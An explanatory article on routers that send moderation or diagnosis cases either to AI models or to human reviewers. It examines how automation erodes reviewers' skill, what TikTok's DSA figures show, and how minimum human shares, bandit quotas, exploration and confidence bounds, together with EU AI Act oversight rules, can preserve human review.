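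| Stale estimate | Old or few answers | People still lead, and score above the router's estimate | No change | No |
| Changed case mix | Recent and plentiful, but from harder cases | People still lead | No change on the same cases | No |

Several explanations can be true at once, and the tests then show how much each contributes. Suppose that a year ago people scored 68% and the model 60% on a fixed set of cases, and that today people score 65% and a new version of the model 61%. People's lead has shrunk from 8 points to 4, with 3 points due to their decline and 1 to the model's improvement. If people need a 6-point lead on these cases to be worth their cost, sending the cases to the model is correct today. But if people had kept their old skill, they would lead by 7 points and should have kept the work. If the router's earlier cuts to people's caseload caused the decline, the shift is self-reinforcing,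 even though the latest step looks correct.

### What TikTok's public figures can show

Outsiders can try the same checks on public data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, the reports also describe moderation teams and their language skills, and a separate database tracks individual moderation decisions almost in real time. TikTok's reports are a useful test because they show a large drop in staff.

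TikTok had 6,287 EU moderators in the last quarter of 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024, according to Kroet (2024), *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. In its latest report, on the first half of 2026, TikTok reported 3,738, according to Social Media Today. That is 64 more than in the second half of 2025 but 41% fewer than in the first half of 2024. Over roughly the same period, TikTok's EU users grew from 135.9 million to 189 million, so the number of moderators per million users fell from about 46 to about 20.

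In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review. For the six months before, Social Media Today reported about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automatic. These percentages leave out posts that reviewers looked at and left up, so the share of cases people decided could be very different from 5.9%. About 6.1 million removals in the first half of 2026 were not automatic. If reviewers removed half of the items they looked at, they decided about 12 million cases, and if they removed one in ten, about 61 million.

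The accuracy figures have a similar problem. In its *Digital Services Act* (2025), TikTok reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. For the second half, it reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The lower figure doesn't establish a decline, because the first covers TikTok's moderation systems in general and the second only automated decisions. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the second-half removals also include comments for the first time, which probably helps explain why the total is four times as large.

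If the 97.6% accuracy figure is correct, about 2.5 million of the 105 million automatic removals in the second half of 2025 were wrong. The figure doesn't cover violations that the model left up. TikTok's announcements also don't give a comparable accuracy figure for reviewers, so nobody outside the company can compare the two.

TikTok's worldwide reports, which are separate from its EU ones, show a faster shift to automated removal. In the last quarter of 2025, automated systems removed 152.6 million of about 175.3 million videos, or 87%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the second quarter of 2026, they accounted for 183.3 million of 188.3 million removals, or 97.4%, the highest share so far, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. Non-automatic removals fell from about 22.7 million to 5 million in half a year.

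The number of videos that TikTok reinstated also fell, from 8.4 million to 6.3 million, although it removed more videos. A better model would produce this drop, but so would fewer users appealing, or whoever decides appeals becoming more inclined to accept the model's decisions. The totals combine automatic and human removals, so they can't show whether the model or the human moderators make more errors.

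There is some sign that the mix of cases reaching human reviewers has changed. 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan* reports TikTok's statement that its specialists review the more complex and disputed cases. The public figures don't show whether TikTok allows for this when it compares reviewers with the model.

The figures therefore show that people have a smaller role, relative to both users and removals. A smaller audience can't explain the smaller workforce, because the audience grew. But a better model, weaker reviewers, a stale estimate or a harder queue would each lead to fewer moderators and more automatic removals, so the figures can't be used to distinguish between these causes. Managers may also have cut staff to save money, without comparing anyone's accuracy. The number of moderators also combines different kinds of work. Kroet reports that in the first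 half of 2024 TikTok reduced its English, French and German moderators and added moderators who were not assigned to a language.

The Digital Services Act provides one public source of third opinions by letting users take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, writes that Appeals Centre Europe, which he runs, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Mediafax's *Comentarii incitatoare la ură, videoclipuri antisemite sau false* reports that the Centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. For TikTok the figure was 83%, the highest of the platforms compared.

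These alarming numbers are not error rates, because users choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose a platform is right on 99% of 10,000 such decisions. If users dispute half of the 100 wrong ones and one in a thousand of the right ones, the dispute body receives about 60 cases and overturns about 83% of them. The percentages also don't show whether a person or a model made the original decision. They do draw attention to violations that a platform leaves up, which TikTok's 97.6% does not cover.

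Better reporting may help with some of this. The Commission has standardised the format of the reports since July 2025, and it discussed data quality and inconsistencies between the reports and the database at its workshop on 2 December 2026. But even consistent counts would not show how reviewers would have done on the posts that the model kept. The annual audits don't fill this gap either. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the audits and risk assessments don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. An auditor with access to TikTok's systems could ask how old its accuracy estimates are and request the results of a blind test on shared cases.

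No public record seems to document the whole loop. That would require following one group of reviewers over time and recording the router's dated estimates of their accuracy, the number and difficulty of the cases they received, and their results on probe cases before and after each cut in their caseload. TikTok's and Meta's published figures contain none of this. The Polish colonoscopy study measured doctors' performance before and after they began working with AI, but no router decided how much work they got. Mou and colleagues used a router that reacted to performance, but their simulated experts could not lose skill from getting fewer cases.

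## Setting a minimum human share

A minimum human share, or floor, is the smallest fraction of cases that the router may leave for people to decide. It protects against the loop even when the router's estimates are wrong, because those estimates can't push the human share below the floor. A floor can serve four purposes, and each calls for a different number and kind of cases.

| Purpose | What determines the size | Which cases |
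|---|---|---|
| Measuring people | The smallest accuracy gap the operator wants to detect | A random sample |
| Keeping skill | The practice each reviewer needs | A varied mix, with feedback |
| Taking over when the model fails | The cases that can't wait for a repair | Ordinary cases of every kind |
| Keeping decisions contestable | The number of people who object | The disputed cases |

### Measuring people

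The paired test needs about 560 probe cases to detect an 8-point gap between people and the model. For an operator with 10,000 cases a month, that is 5.6% of the stream, or 1.9% if the operator spreads the test over a quarter. For a platform with 10,000 cases a day, it is less than 0.2% of a month's cases. The floor for measurement should therefore be a number of cases rather than a percentage, since a 5% floor would be slightly too small for the operator's monthly test and far larger than the platform needs.

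The number of cases grows quickly if the operator wants to detect smaller gaps or estimate performance separately for each language. Detecting a gap of 4 points takes about 2,260 cases, or 7.5% of the smaller operator's quarterly stream. If the router keeps separate estimates for ten languages, each language needs its own 560 cases, or 19% of the quarterly stream in total. The operator can pool languages or collect answers for longer, but pooling can hide weak performance in one language, and the oldest answers may no longer reflect how reviewers perform.

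The model's decision can take effect on a probe case while a reviewer who hasn't seen it decides the same case. The reviewer's answer is used only for measurement. These cases take reviewing time but don't add errors or delay, and strictly speaking they don't count towards the human share.

### How large a floor the skill model implies

Huang and Vishnoi's equations give a rough idea of how much work people need to keep their skill. Requiring people to do at least a share *f* of the work caps delegation at 1 − *f*. Huang and Vishnoi don't study such a cap, but the calculation below uses their stylised model.

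Suppose the AI is better than the person, so delegation rises until it hits the cap and stays there. Skill then settles at the level for fixed delegation of 1 − *f*:

> θ = *f* / (*f* + Δ(1 − *f*))

If this skill is below the AI's skill *a*, the AI stays ahead, delegation stays at the cap, and the person is stuck. If it is above *a*, the person overtakes the AI on the way there. Delegation then falls, practice increases, and the person ends with full skill. The low-skill outcome therefore disappears only if

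> *f* > Δ*a* / (1 − *a* + Δ*a*)

With the default values, *a* = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the floor has to exceed two thirds for the person's skill to recover fully. A 10% floor leaves skill at about 0.05, hardly better than no floor, and a 60% floor leaves it at 0.43. With a 70% floor, the person overtakes the AI and recovers completely. Two thirds is also one minus the delegation at the model's balance point, where the paths divide.

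The required floor depends heavily on two numbers that an operator is unlikely to know.

| Decay rate Δ | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.8 | AI skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 44% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| 2 (default) | 67% | 89% | 95% |

A better AI requires a larger minimum human share, because delegation falls only after the person becomes better than the AI. At an AI skill of 0.9, people would have to do most of the work, and few operators would accept that. The model also assumes that people's accuracy doesn't level off below the AI's. If it does, no minimum share will make them overtake the AI.

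An operator may have a more modest aim, such as keeping reviewers skilled enough to notice errors. Substituting the target skill for *a* in the same formula gives the required floor. With Δ = 2, keeping skill at 0.25 requires a 40% floor. The model doesn't specify how much skill a person needs to notice errors, so the operator would have to find that out separately.

In the model, the floor can also be temporary. Once a person is better than the AI and delegates less than at the balance point, delegation falls even without a cap. New reviewers could therefore start with a high floor that the operator later lowers. Huang and Vishnoi similarly note that early independent practice can move a learner to the high-skill side of the boundary. But the AI may improve in the meantime, so the operator would need to check again before removing the floor.

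### A small floor in the router example

Routers that sort cases by difficulty need a separate calculation. In the earlier example with a strong practice effect, a team that started with 38% of cases lost them all. The table shows what happens to that team when the operator sets a minimum share. The net gain is the accuracy people add over the model alone, minus the 6-point penalty for each human decision.

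| Floor | Human share in the long run | Net gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.2 points |
| 20% | 20% | −0.1 points |
| 30% | 30% | +0.2 points |
| 41% | 50% | +1.5 points |

A floor just above the tipping point of 40% moves the team to the better outcome, and the router then sends people more cases than the floor requires. Floors below about 24% lose slightly more than they gain. At 10%, reviewers get so little practice that their error rate on the hardest case rises from 40% to 46%, and their small remaining lead isn't worth the cost of their time.

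In this example, an operator can't justify a 10% floor by its effect on accuracy. The reason to have one would be to let people measure the model, notice when it goes wrong or take over from it, and the calculation leaves out these benefits. The numbers are invented, but real operators may face the same problem if losing practice greatly reduces people's skill.

### Share of the stream or cases per person

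Reviewers learn from the cases they decide themselves, whatever fraction of the stream those cases make up. Suppose ten reviewers used to decide all 10,000 cases a month, 1,000 each, and the operator now sets a floor of 5%. The operator can split the remaining 500 cases among all ten reviewers, 50 each, or between two, 250 each. If we treat a reviewer's fraction of their old workload as *f* in the skill formula, each reviewer ends with a skill of about 0.03 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Both are low, but each of the two reviewers keeps more than five times as much skill as each of the ten would.

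A percentage floor also requires more or fewer human decisions as the number of cases changes. If a wave of easy spam doubles a stream of 10,000 cases a month, a 5% floor requires 1,000 human decisions instead of 500. If the stream halves, the operator can halve each reviewer's practice and still meet the floor. A minimum number of cases per person prevents that drop in practice.

Concentrating the cases on two reviewers has drawbacks. The eight who get no cases lose their skill, and if one of the other two falls ill, only one practised reviewer is left. Two people are also unlikely to know all the languages that ten did. The operator also has to spread the cases out. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. A reviewer can do 250 cases a month at about 12 per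 working day, but would probably do worse reviewing them all in two sittings.

### Minimums in medicine and aviation

Some professions already require each person to do a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a doctor who interprets mammograms must have read at least 960 over the previous 24 months, an average of 40 a month. The breast screening programme in England expects at least 5,000 a year, or about 417 a month. If similar minimums applied to moderation, ten reviewers with 50 cases each a month would meet the American one, while two reviewers with 250 each would fall short of the English one.

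The evidence for these minimums doesn't establish a specific number. Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, compared radiologists who read different numbers of mammograms. Those who read more raised fewer false alarms and found a similar share of cancers. Practice may explain this, but good readers may also attract more work or choose to specialise. A high minimum also excludes people who read few mammograms, which matters in places with few radiologists.

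US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration also issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, but it did not specify a number of hours.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Moderation and diagnosis consist almost entirely of judgement, so three cases every 90 days would probably not be enough. The study also suggests that practice should include the work that software normally does.

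*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, extends the comparison with pilots to office work. It argues that organisations should require structured practice without AI, not leave it to individual good intentions. This is sensible, but the minimums in mammography and aviation can't be carried over directly. An operator could start with a minimum per person, then adjust it after comparing how accurately reviewers with different workloads judge the same probe cases.

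### Taking over when the model fails

A model may fail suddenly, for example after a faulty update, or an operator may have to switch it off because it has missed a new type of abuse. The operator then needs enough practised people to decide the cases that can't wait. Let *c* be the fraction of the stream they must be able to absorb, and *m* the fraction of a full workload that keeps a reviewer competent. The floor is then

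> *f* = *c* × *m*

Suppose a reviewer can decide 1,000 cases a month, and the staff must be able to absorb 40% of a monthly stream of 10,000. That takes four reviewers. If each needs a quarter of a full workload to stay competent, the minimum human share is 1,000 cases, or 10% of the stream. If the staff had to be able to absorb the whole stream, the minimum would be 25%. The quarter is an assumed value of *m*, which nobody seems to have measured for moderators. If the real figure is one half, both minimums double.

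People who can judge individual cases may still struggle to run the whole operation without the model. Besides sending reviewers the scattered cases that make up the minimum human share, an operator could switch the model off for an hour on part of the stream and let reviewers handle that part alone. This would show how fast they work, which cases they prioritize, and whether their tools still function without the model's scores.

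### Keeping decisions contestable

Someone whose post a platform has removed may want a person to review the decision. The minimum human share needed for these reviews depends on how many people object. If 200 of 10,000 decisions lead to complaints, people must review 2% of decisions, but a mistaken mass removal could bring in 1,000 complaints in a week. The operator should therefore guarantee a human decision to everyone who asks for one, with spare staff for busy weeks, instead of reserving a fixed percentage of decisions for human review.

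EU law already requires human involvement in some decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not decide complaints about moderation solely by automated means. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators have made clear that a token human review doesn't satisfy the GDPR rule. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data, so the right to a human decision also depends on people keeping their skills.

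Disputed cases can't replace the random sample, because users choose which decisions to dispute, but they can count as practice. The operator with four reserve reviewers needs 560 cases for measurement, 200 for complaints and 1,000 for practice. If no case serves more than one purpose, that is 17.6% of the stream. But if reviewers learn the right answers to probe cases afterwards, the 560 probes and 200 complaints also count as practice, and the router only has to add 240 ordinary hard cases. The total is then 1,000 cases, or 10% of the stream.

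### Why the floor shouldn't consist only of the hardest cases

A router that minimises errors will fill any minimum human share with the cases where people most outperform the model. In the example with unchanged reviewers, people are 9.5 points more accurate than the model on the hardest 10% of cases and 5 points more accurate on a random 10%. With 10,000 cases, sending people the hardest 1,000 gives 95 extra correct answers, while sending them a random 1,000 gives 50. Random selection therefore gives 45 fewer correct answers, so a router left to choose the cases will never select them at random.

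The random floor is worth that drawback partly because it lets people see the model's mistakes on cases it would otherwise keep. When people decide the hardest 40% of cases in the example, the model is wrong on 15% of those it keeps. A reviewer who gets 100 random cases from that group will see about 15 mistakes, while one who gets only the hardest cases will see none of them, however large the floor. The operator also can't learn from the hardest cases how well people would do on easier ones.

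Easy cases also help people judge hard ones. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that when automation leaves people with only rare, complex cases, they lose the awareness that routine work gives them and so handle those cases badly. The paper suggests giving people some tasks that a system focused on efficiency would assign to AI. For junior staff, it proposes a router that tracks each person's progress and picks tasks at the edge of their ability. This makes sense for training, but those tasks would be a poor basis for measuring juniors against the model, since the router would have chosen them for their difficulty.

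The kinds of cases people practise on also affect how useful their skill is. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two learning histories leave people with the same unaided accuracy of 68%, but able to correct different shares of the AI's errors. This reverses which way of working is best for the next stage. Suppose the model is wrong on 40 of 100 cases and people are right on 68. They could correct all 40 of its errors or only 8. A floor should therefore include kinds of cases that the model gets wrong, which an operator can find from the errors in the random sample.

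### Routers with a guaranteed minimum

Researchers have built minimum shares into bandit algorithms, mostly for fairness. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) gives each option a quota. An option with quota *r* must have received at least *r* × *t* of the first *t* choices, rounded down, for every *t*. Before each choice, the method checks whether any option has fallen too far behind its quota. If one has, the method chooses it. Otherwise, an ordinary learning algorithm decides. An operator can set how far an option may fall behind and can use any learning algorithm.

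The guarantee holds at every point in time, so it suits human reviewers better than an earlier kind that covers only the long-run average. Under a long-run guarantee, a router could send people no cases for six months and make up for it later, but by then they would have lost practice.

The quotas also keep a wrong estimate of a reviewer from becoming permanent. If the good reviewer who failed the 20-answer check used to get 400 cases a month, a 5% floor on that workload would send them 20 cases a month, about as many as it takes to correct their estimate.

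If people are less accurate than the model, a human quota adds errors for as long as it applies. With a 5-point gap and a 10% floor, it adds 50 errors per 10,000 cases. Patil and colleagues also calculate a different kind of regret, measured against the best policy that respects the same quotas. For the well-known learning algorithm UCB1, this regret eventually stops growing because the quota cases provide all the evidence the algorithm needs. In this example, the total would be no more than about 0.2 correct answers. That figure leaves out the 50 errors per 10,000 cases, so it doesn't measure the accuracy lost to the floor. The regret can also take a long time to stop growing, about 410,000 cases by the researchers' formula when the gap is 5 points and 20,000 when it is 20 points.

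Patil and colleagues require each quota to be less than one divided by the number of options, so with one model and one group of people the floor must be below 50%. They reason that guaranteeing any option more than an equal share would itself be unfair. That argument makes sense for advertisers or workers who compete for a resource, but not for a floor meant to preserve skill. A floor of two thirds, as in the skill model, would break their rule.

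*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) offers two versions of a minimum rate. The strict version reserves fixed turns for each option. With two options and a 25% minimum, for example, each block of four turns reserves one turn for each option, and the algorithm chooses freely in the other two. The random version guarantees the rate only on average. With two options and a 10% minimum, it picks the option that looks best 80% of the time and otherwise chooses between the two at random.

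For deferral, the random version has the advantage of giving each case a known minimum chance of reaching a person, which creates the overlap that the weighting method needs to estimate people's accuracy on the whole stream. But it may send people no cases from small categories. If only 20 posts in a language arrive each month, a 10% rate sends people none of them in about 12% of months. The operator could use fixed slots for such categories and random selection elsewhere.

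Claure and colleagues also tested how people respond to a guaranteed minimum share. They analyzed data from 282 online participants who played a cooperative version of Tetris in pairs. An algorithm repeatedly decided which player would place the next seven pieces, learning from their scores. It guaranteed each player at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns. Weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with 25%. The researchers had expected higher minimums to lower the team's score, but they found no drop, and median scores were higher with higher minimums.

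This is limited evidence that a floor can be set with little loss of performance. Each game lasted only 30 turns, so a drop could have gone undetected. Both players were human, while in deferral the alternative is a model that may be far more accurate. The result on trust could still matter to an operator who wants experienced reviewers to stay.

None of these quotas controls how difficult the cases are. If ordinary deferrals count towards a 10% minimum and the router already sends people the hardest 12% of cases, the minimum is always met without people seeing any randomly selected cases. The operator needs a separate quota for those.

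### Limits on the human share during training

A designer can also build the floor into the router's training. Zhang and colleagues' fatigue-aware method, from April 2026, trains a router to maximise accuracy while keeping the human workload between a lower and an upper limit. The training process raises one penalty if people get too few cases on average, until the router defers more, and a second penalty if they get too many. To get a human share of about 60%, the researchers set the limits at 55% and 65%.

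Fixing the human share makes it easier to see how well a router uses people's time. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with four others on four image datasets, using simulated people who warm up and then tire. Averaged over the full range of human shares, its accuracy was 3 points higher than the best competitor's on one dataset and 0.9 to 1.5 points higher on the other three. It also did best when the simulated person tired the way the mammogram readers had. An operator who must give people a certain share of cases can therefore gain some accuracy by choosing when to send those cases.

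The training penalties keep the average human workload within limits on the training data, but they don't guarantee a minimum human share in use, because the router doesn't count how many cases people have received. If more of the incoming cases start to look easy for the model, the human share can fall below the lower limit. An operator can add a running quota like Patil and colleagues' on top of the trained router. Because the router is trained for accuracy, it will still tend to send people the cases where they improve accuracy most.

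### The case against a floor

A minimum human share makes some decisions worse where the model is more accurate than people. If the model is right on 97% of a type of case and people on 90%, a minimum that gives people 1,000 of these cases a month adds 70 errors. Tomašev and colleagues describe the inefficiency of giving people work for practice as minor. It may be minor when a reviewer leaves up a spam post, but not when a doctor misses a cancer that the model would have found.

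Where the stakes are high, the operator can use the model's answer and record the person's only for comparison. People still get practice if they later learn the right answer. But they may take less care when their answer has no effect, and anyone who objects to an automated decision still doesn't get a decision from a person.

Even when people's answers are final, a small test can prevent more errors than it causes. Suppose the router sends all 4,000 hard cases a month to the model. If the model is 7 points better than people on them, sending people 560 of these cases each quarter as a test causes 39 extra errors a time, or 157 a year. If people are 8 points better, the router causes 320 extra errors a month, and finding this out after three months instead of a year prevents 2,880. The test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, so on average it prevents more errors than it causes if the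 chance that the router is wrong exceeds about 6%.

A minimum human share can also delay decisions. A model can remove a violent threat within seconds, while a person may get to it hours later. In such cases, the model can act first and a reviewer can then decide without seeing what it did. Delays also grow if the operator sets a minimum without hiring enough reviewers to meet it. With a minimum of 1,000 cases a month and staff who can handle 900, the backlog reaches 1,200 after a year, more than a month's work.

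Reviewers may also meet a floor without exercising judgement. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who get too many requests for review start approving them without proper checks. Reviewers in a deferral system have no model answer to approve, but they can still guess or apply a crude rule to clear a quota, and the recorded human share would stay at the floor. The operator can look for this by comparing how long reviewers spend on each case with their accuracy on probe cases. If accuracy falls as reviewers speed up, the operator can lower the quota, since making fewer decisions carefully is better practice than making more of them hastily.

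### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

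The Article sets no minimum human share. The only relevant number it gives is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control.

On the wording alone, a router could comply without sending any cases to people, as long as trained staff monitor the model and can override it. Sending people 40% of cases might not be enough to comply if nobody can see or correct the model's decisions on the other 60%.

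The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Content moderation by online platforms is not on the Act's list, so Article 14 would not normally apply to the moderation systems in most of the examples here.

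The World Economic Forum piece argues that regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can tell when to do so. Operators of high-risk systems will have to show that their overseers are competent. Reviewers' results on blind probe cases would be better evidence of this than the percentage of cases they decide.

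## Rules that slow, stop or reverse the loss of human review

Requiring humans to review a minimum share of cases limits how far the loop can go, whichever link is driving it. Other safeguards act on particular links. Some collect missing evidence about reviewers, some change how strongly the router reacts to that evidence, and some rebuild skills that reviewers have lost.

### Sending some cases at random

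Exploration means sometimes choosing an option that doesn't look best in order to learn about it. It repairs the missing evidence that keeps a wrong estimate in place. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* builds it into deferral. After each case, its algorithm learns only whether the choice it made was right. On case number *t* it usually makes the choice that looks best, but with probability γ it picks at random among all possible answers and all available experts, where

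> γ = the smaller of 1/2 and 1/*t*^(1/3)

On a platform with two possible answers, remove or keep, and one team of reviewers, the algorithm has three options. At the thousandth case, γ is 10%, and the reviewers get a third of that, or 3.3% of cases. At the millionth case, they get 0.33%. The chance of choosing each option is always known, so the algorithm can weight what it learns by the inverse of that chance.

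The random choices also reduce accuracy. Over the first million cases, the algorithm explores on about 15,000, and on 10,000 of those it issues a random "remove" or "keep", which is wrong half the time. An operator with reviewers can avoid most of these errors by sending exploratory cases only to them, since a reliable human answer also shows which label was right.

The paper proves that total regret grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) over *T* cases, so the bound on average regret per case halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. If one choice is almost certainly the best on every case, the bound improves to the square root of *T*. Regret is measured against the best single linear rule, and the proof assumes that linear rules suit the problem. The proof also allows experts to come and go and their accuracy to change in any pattern, but the pattern has to be fixed in advance. That assumption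 fails if reviewers lose skill because the algorithm stopped sending them cases.

The researchers tested a variant on 100,000 news stories, with three simulated experts who each knew some of the four topics. Accuracy rose during the run, even though the experts changed specialities and were not always available. On images with real human labels, the method beat a rule based on the model's confidence. Neither test involved people whose skill depended on their workload.

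Fading exploration suits stable conditions. After a year, an operator with 10,000 cases a month and ten reviewers, each treated as a separate expert, would send each reviewer about 17 random cases a month. That is fewer than the 20 answers in the earlier check, and fewer than two per language if the router keeps separate estimates for ten languages. If a reviewer's performance recovers in the second year, the router's estimates could take a long time to reflect it.

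Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study how to allocate a limited number of checks when the options keep changing. Their method, which they analyse theoretically, uses about half the checks to maintain a minimum rate throughout the period. It adds more whenever the number used falls behind an even pace. It also runs several schedules at once, short ones to catch sudden changes and long ones to catch slow drift. The minimum rate matters because a change goes unseen until the next check, and losses build up in the meantime.

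Their bound on the total loss shrinks with the cube root of the number of checks, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Halving the number of checks raises the bound by only about 26%, and an operator would need eight times as many checks to cut the bound in half. This favours a small, steady budget of checks over a large one. In their model, a check reveals the result of whichever option the system chose, so an operator still has to send people cases to check how well they decide.

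### Routing on an upper confidence bound

A router can also compare the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy that is still plausible given a reviewer's record. A reviewer with few answers then keeps getting cases until there is strong evidence that the model is more accurate. This helps prevent a chance run of errors from ending a reviewer's work.

In the earlier check on 20 answers, a reviewer with 16 correct failed because 80% is below the model's 85%. The 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's score extends to 92%, so a router that compares the upper end of the interval with the model's 85% keeps the reviewer. Under this rule, a reviewer loses the work only with 13 or fewer correct answers.

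| Rule after 20 answers | Chance of dropping a 90% reviewer | Chance of keeping an 80% reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop if measured accuracy is below 85% | 13% | 41% |
| Drop if the upper end of the interval is below 85% | 0.2% | 91% |

The new rule keeps weaker reviewers longer. A reviewer who scores 80% needs about 200 answers before the upper end of the estimated range falls below 85%. That delay causes about 10 extra errors, whereas dropping a good reviewer causes errors indefinitely. When the router scores only the latest 20 answers, the new rule drops about 2% of the good reviewers within ten batches, compared with 76% under the old rule.

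Still, the few reviewers it does drop never come back, because their interval stays the same. The standard algorithm UCB1 solves this by adding a bonus that grows with time. It scores each option as

> measured accuracy + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of cases so far and *n* is how many this option has received. For someone who gets no cases, *n* stands still while *t* grows, so their score eventually rises enough for another try.

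UCB1 makes many extra errors to achieve this when accuracies are close. If the model is known to be right 85% of the time, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time would get about 7,400 of the first 10,000 cases, which would lead to about 370 extra errors. An operator would probably use a smaller bonus, which would raise the chance of dropping good reviewers for a long time.

A confidence bound on reviewers' accuracy doesn't correct for case difficulty. If reviewers receive only hard cases, more answers narrow the interval around a figure that is lower than their accuracy on the whole stream. However narrow the interval, comparing that figure with the model's accuracy is biased against the reviewers unless the router scores the model on the same cases.

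### Letting old estimates expire

Some routers simply hold the last value they observed, as the network that Mou and colleagues tested does. The alternative is to let an estimate drift back towards a prior, meaning what the operator would expect of a reviewer without recent evidence. In a simple version,

> estimate after *w* weeks = prior + (last estimate − prior) × 0.9^*w*

Suppose the prior is the team's usual accuracy of 88%, and the unlucky reviewer's estimate starts at 80%. As the estimate moves toward the prior, it passes the model's 85% in the tenth week, and the router tries the reviewer again. If the reviewer's accuracy is 80%, 20 new cases lead to about one more error than the model would have made. If the prior is 84%, however, the estimate never reaches 85% and the reviewer gets no more cases. The router can avoid this by also treating older estimates as more uncertain and combining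 them with a confidence bound.

In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a router learn such drift from data. Their system either makes its own forecast or, for a penalty, consults an expert, which is another forecasting model. It sees an expert's forecast only when it consults that expert. It learns how each expert's errors tend to change over time from an archive of every expert's forecasts and the actual outcomes. During use, it keeps updating its estimates for every expert, including those it doesn't consult and those temporarily unavailable.

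One expert's answer also changes the system's estimates of the others. If two experts' forecasts have the same uncertainty and a correlation of 0.5, and one forecast is 4 units higher than expected, the expected value of the other rises by 2 units and its variance falls by a quarter. A similar method could use one reviewer's results on a new kind of post to update the estimate for a colleague. But such correlations come from a time when both were working. If one has since had few cases and the other many, the busy reviewer's results are weak evidence of the idle one's skill.

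The researchers temporarily withdrew experts and compared keeping the running belief with starting afresh when an expert returned. On data from Jena, Germany, the average cost was 2.906 with the running belief and 2.915 with a fresh start. Keeping the belief lowered the average cost by only 0.3%, though most of that gain came just after an expert returned.

Their results also weaken the case for exploration. The router is greedy, meaning it always picks the option with the lowest expected cost. On the Jena data its cost was 2.502, compared with 2.766 and 3.071 for two rules that used the same learning method but explored. Montreuil and colleagues prove that a greedy router can do well without exploring if its archive is good enough to separate accurate models of the experts from inaccurate ones, or if the outcomes that arrive during use reveal the cost differences.

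Human review often doesn't meet these conditions. The archive dates from before the router changed people's work, so it can't show how they perform after months with few cases. In content moderation, the system may also learn the right answer only when someone reviews the post. The theory assumes that consulting an expert changes only what the system observes, but giving a reviewer more cases also changes how the reviewer performs. Even where the method works, it keeps costs low but doesn't necessarily keep experts involved. On the Delhi data, it had the lowest cost of all the routers tested and consulted an expert in 8 of 472 rounds.

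Forgetting old observations can also make a rule perform worse when nothing has changed. In the experiments in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, a rule that gradually discounted old observations had a higher cost than two similar rules without discounting on three of four data streams, and a slightly lower cost on the fourth. In the worst case, its cost was 11% higher than that of the better of the two. An operator should therefore choose how quickly observations expire based on how fast reviewers and posts change, which the probe cases can show.

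### Asking a person without handing over the decision

Under ordinary deferral, the person's answer stands, so a router asks only people whose answers it would accept unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* separates asking for an answer from accepting it. Its system buys an expert's answer and corrects it before use. The paper's example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts are worth the fee once the bias is removed, but may not be without that correction.

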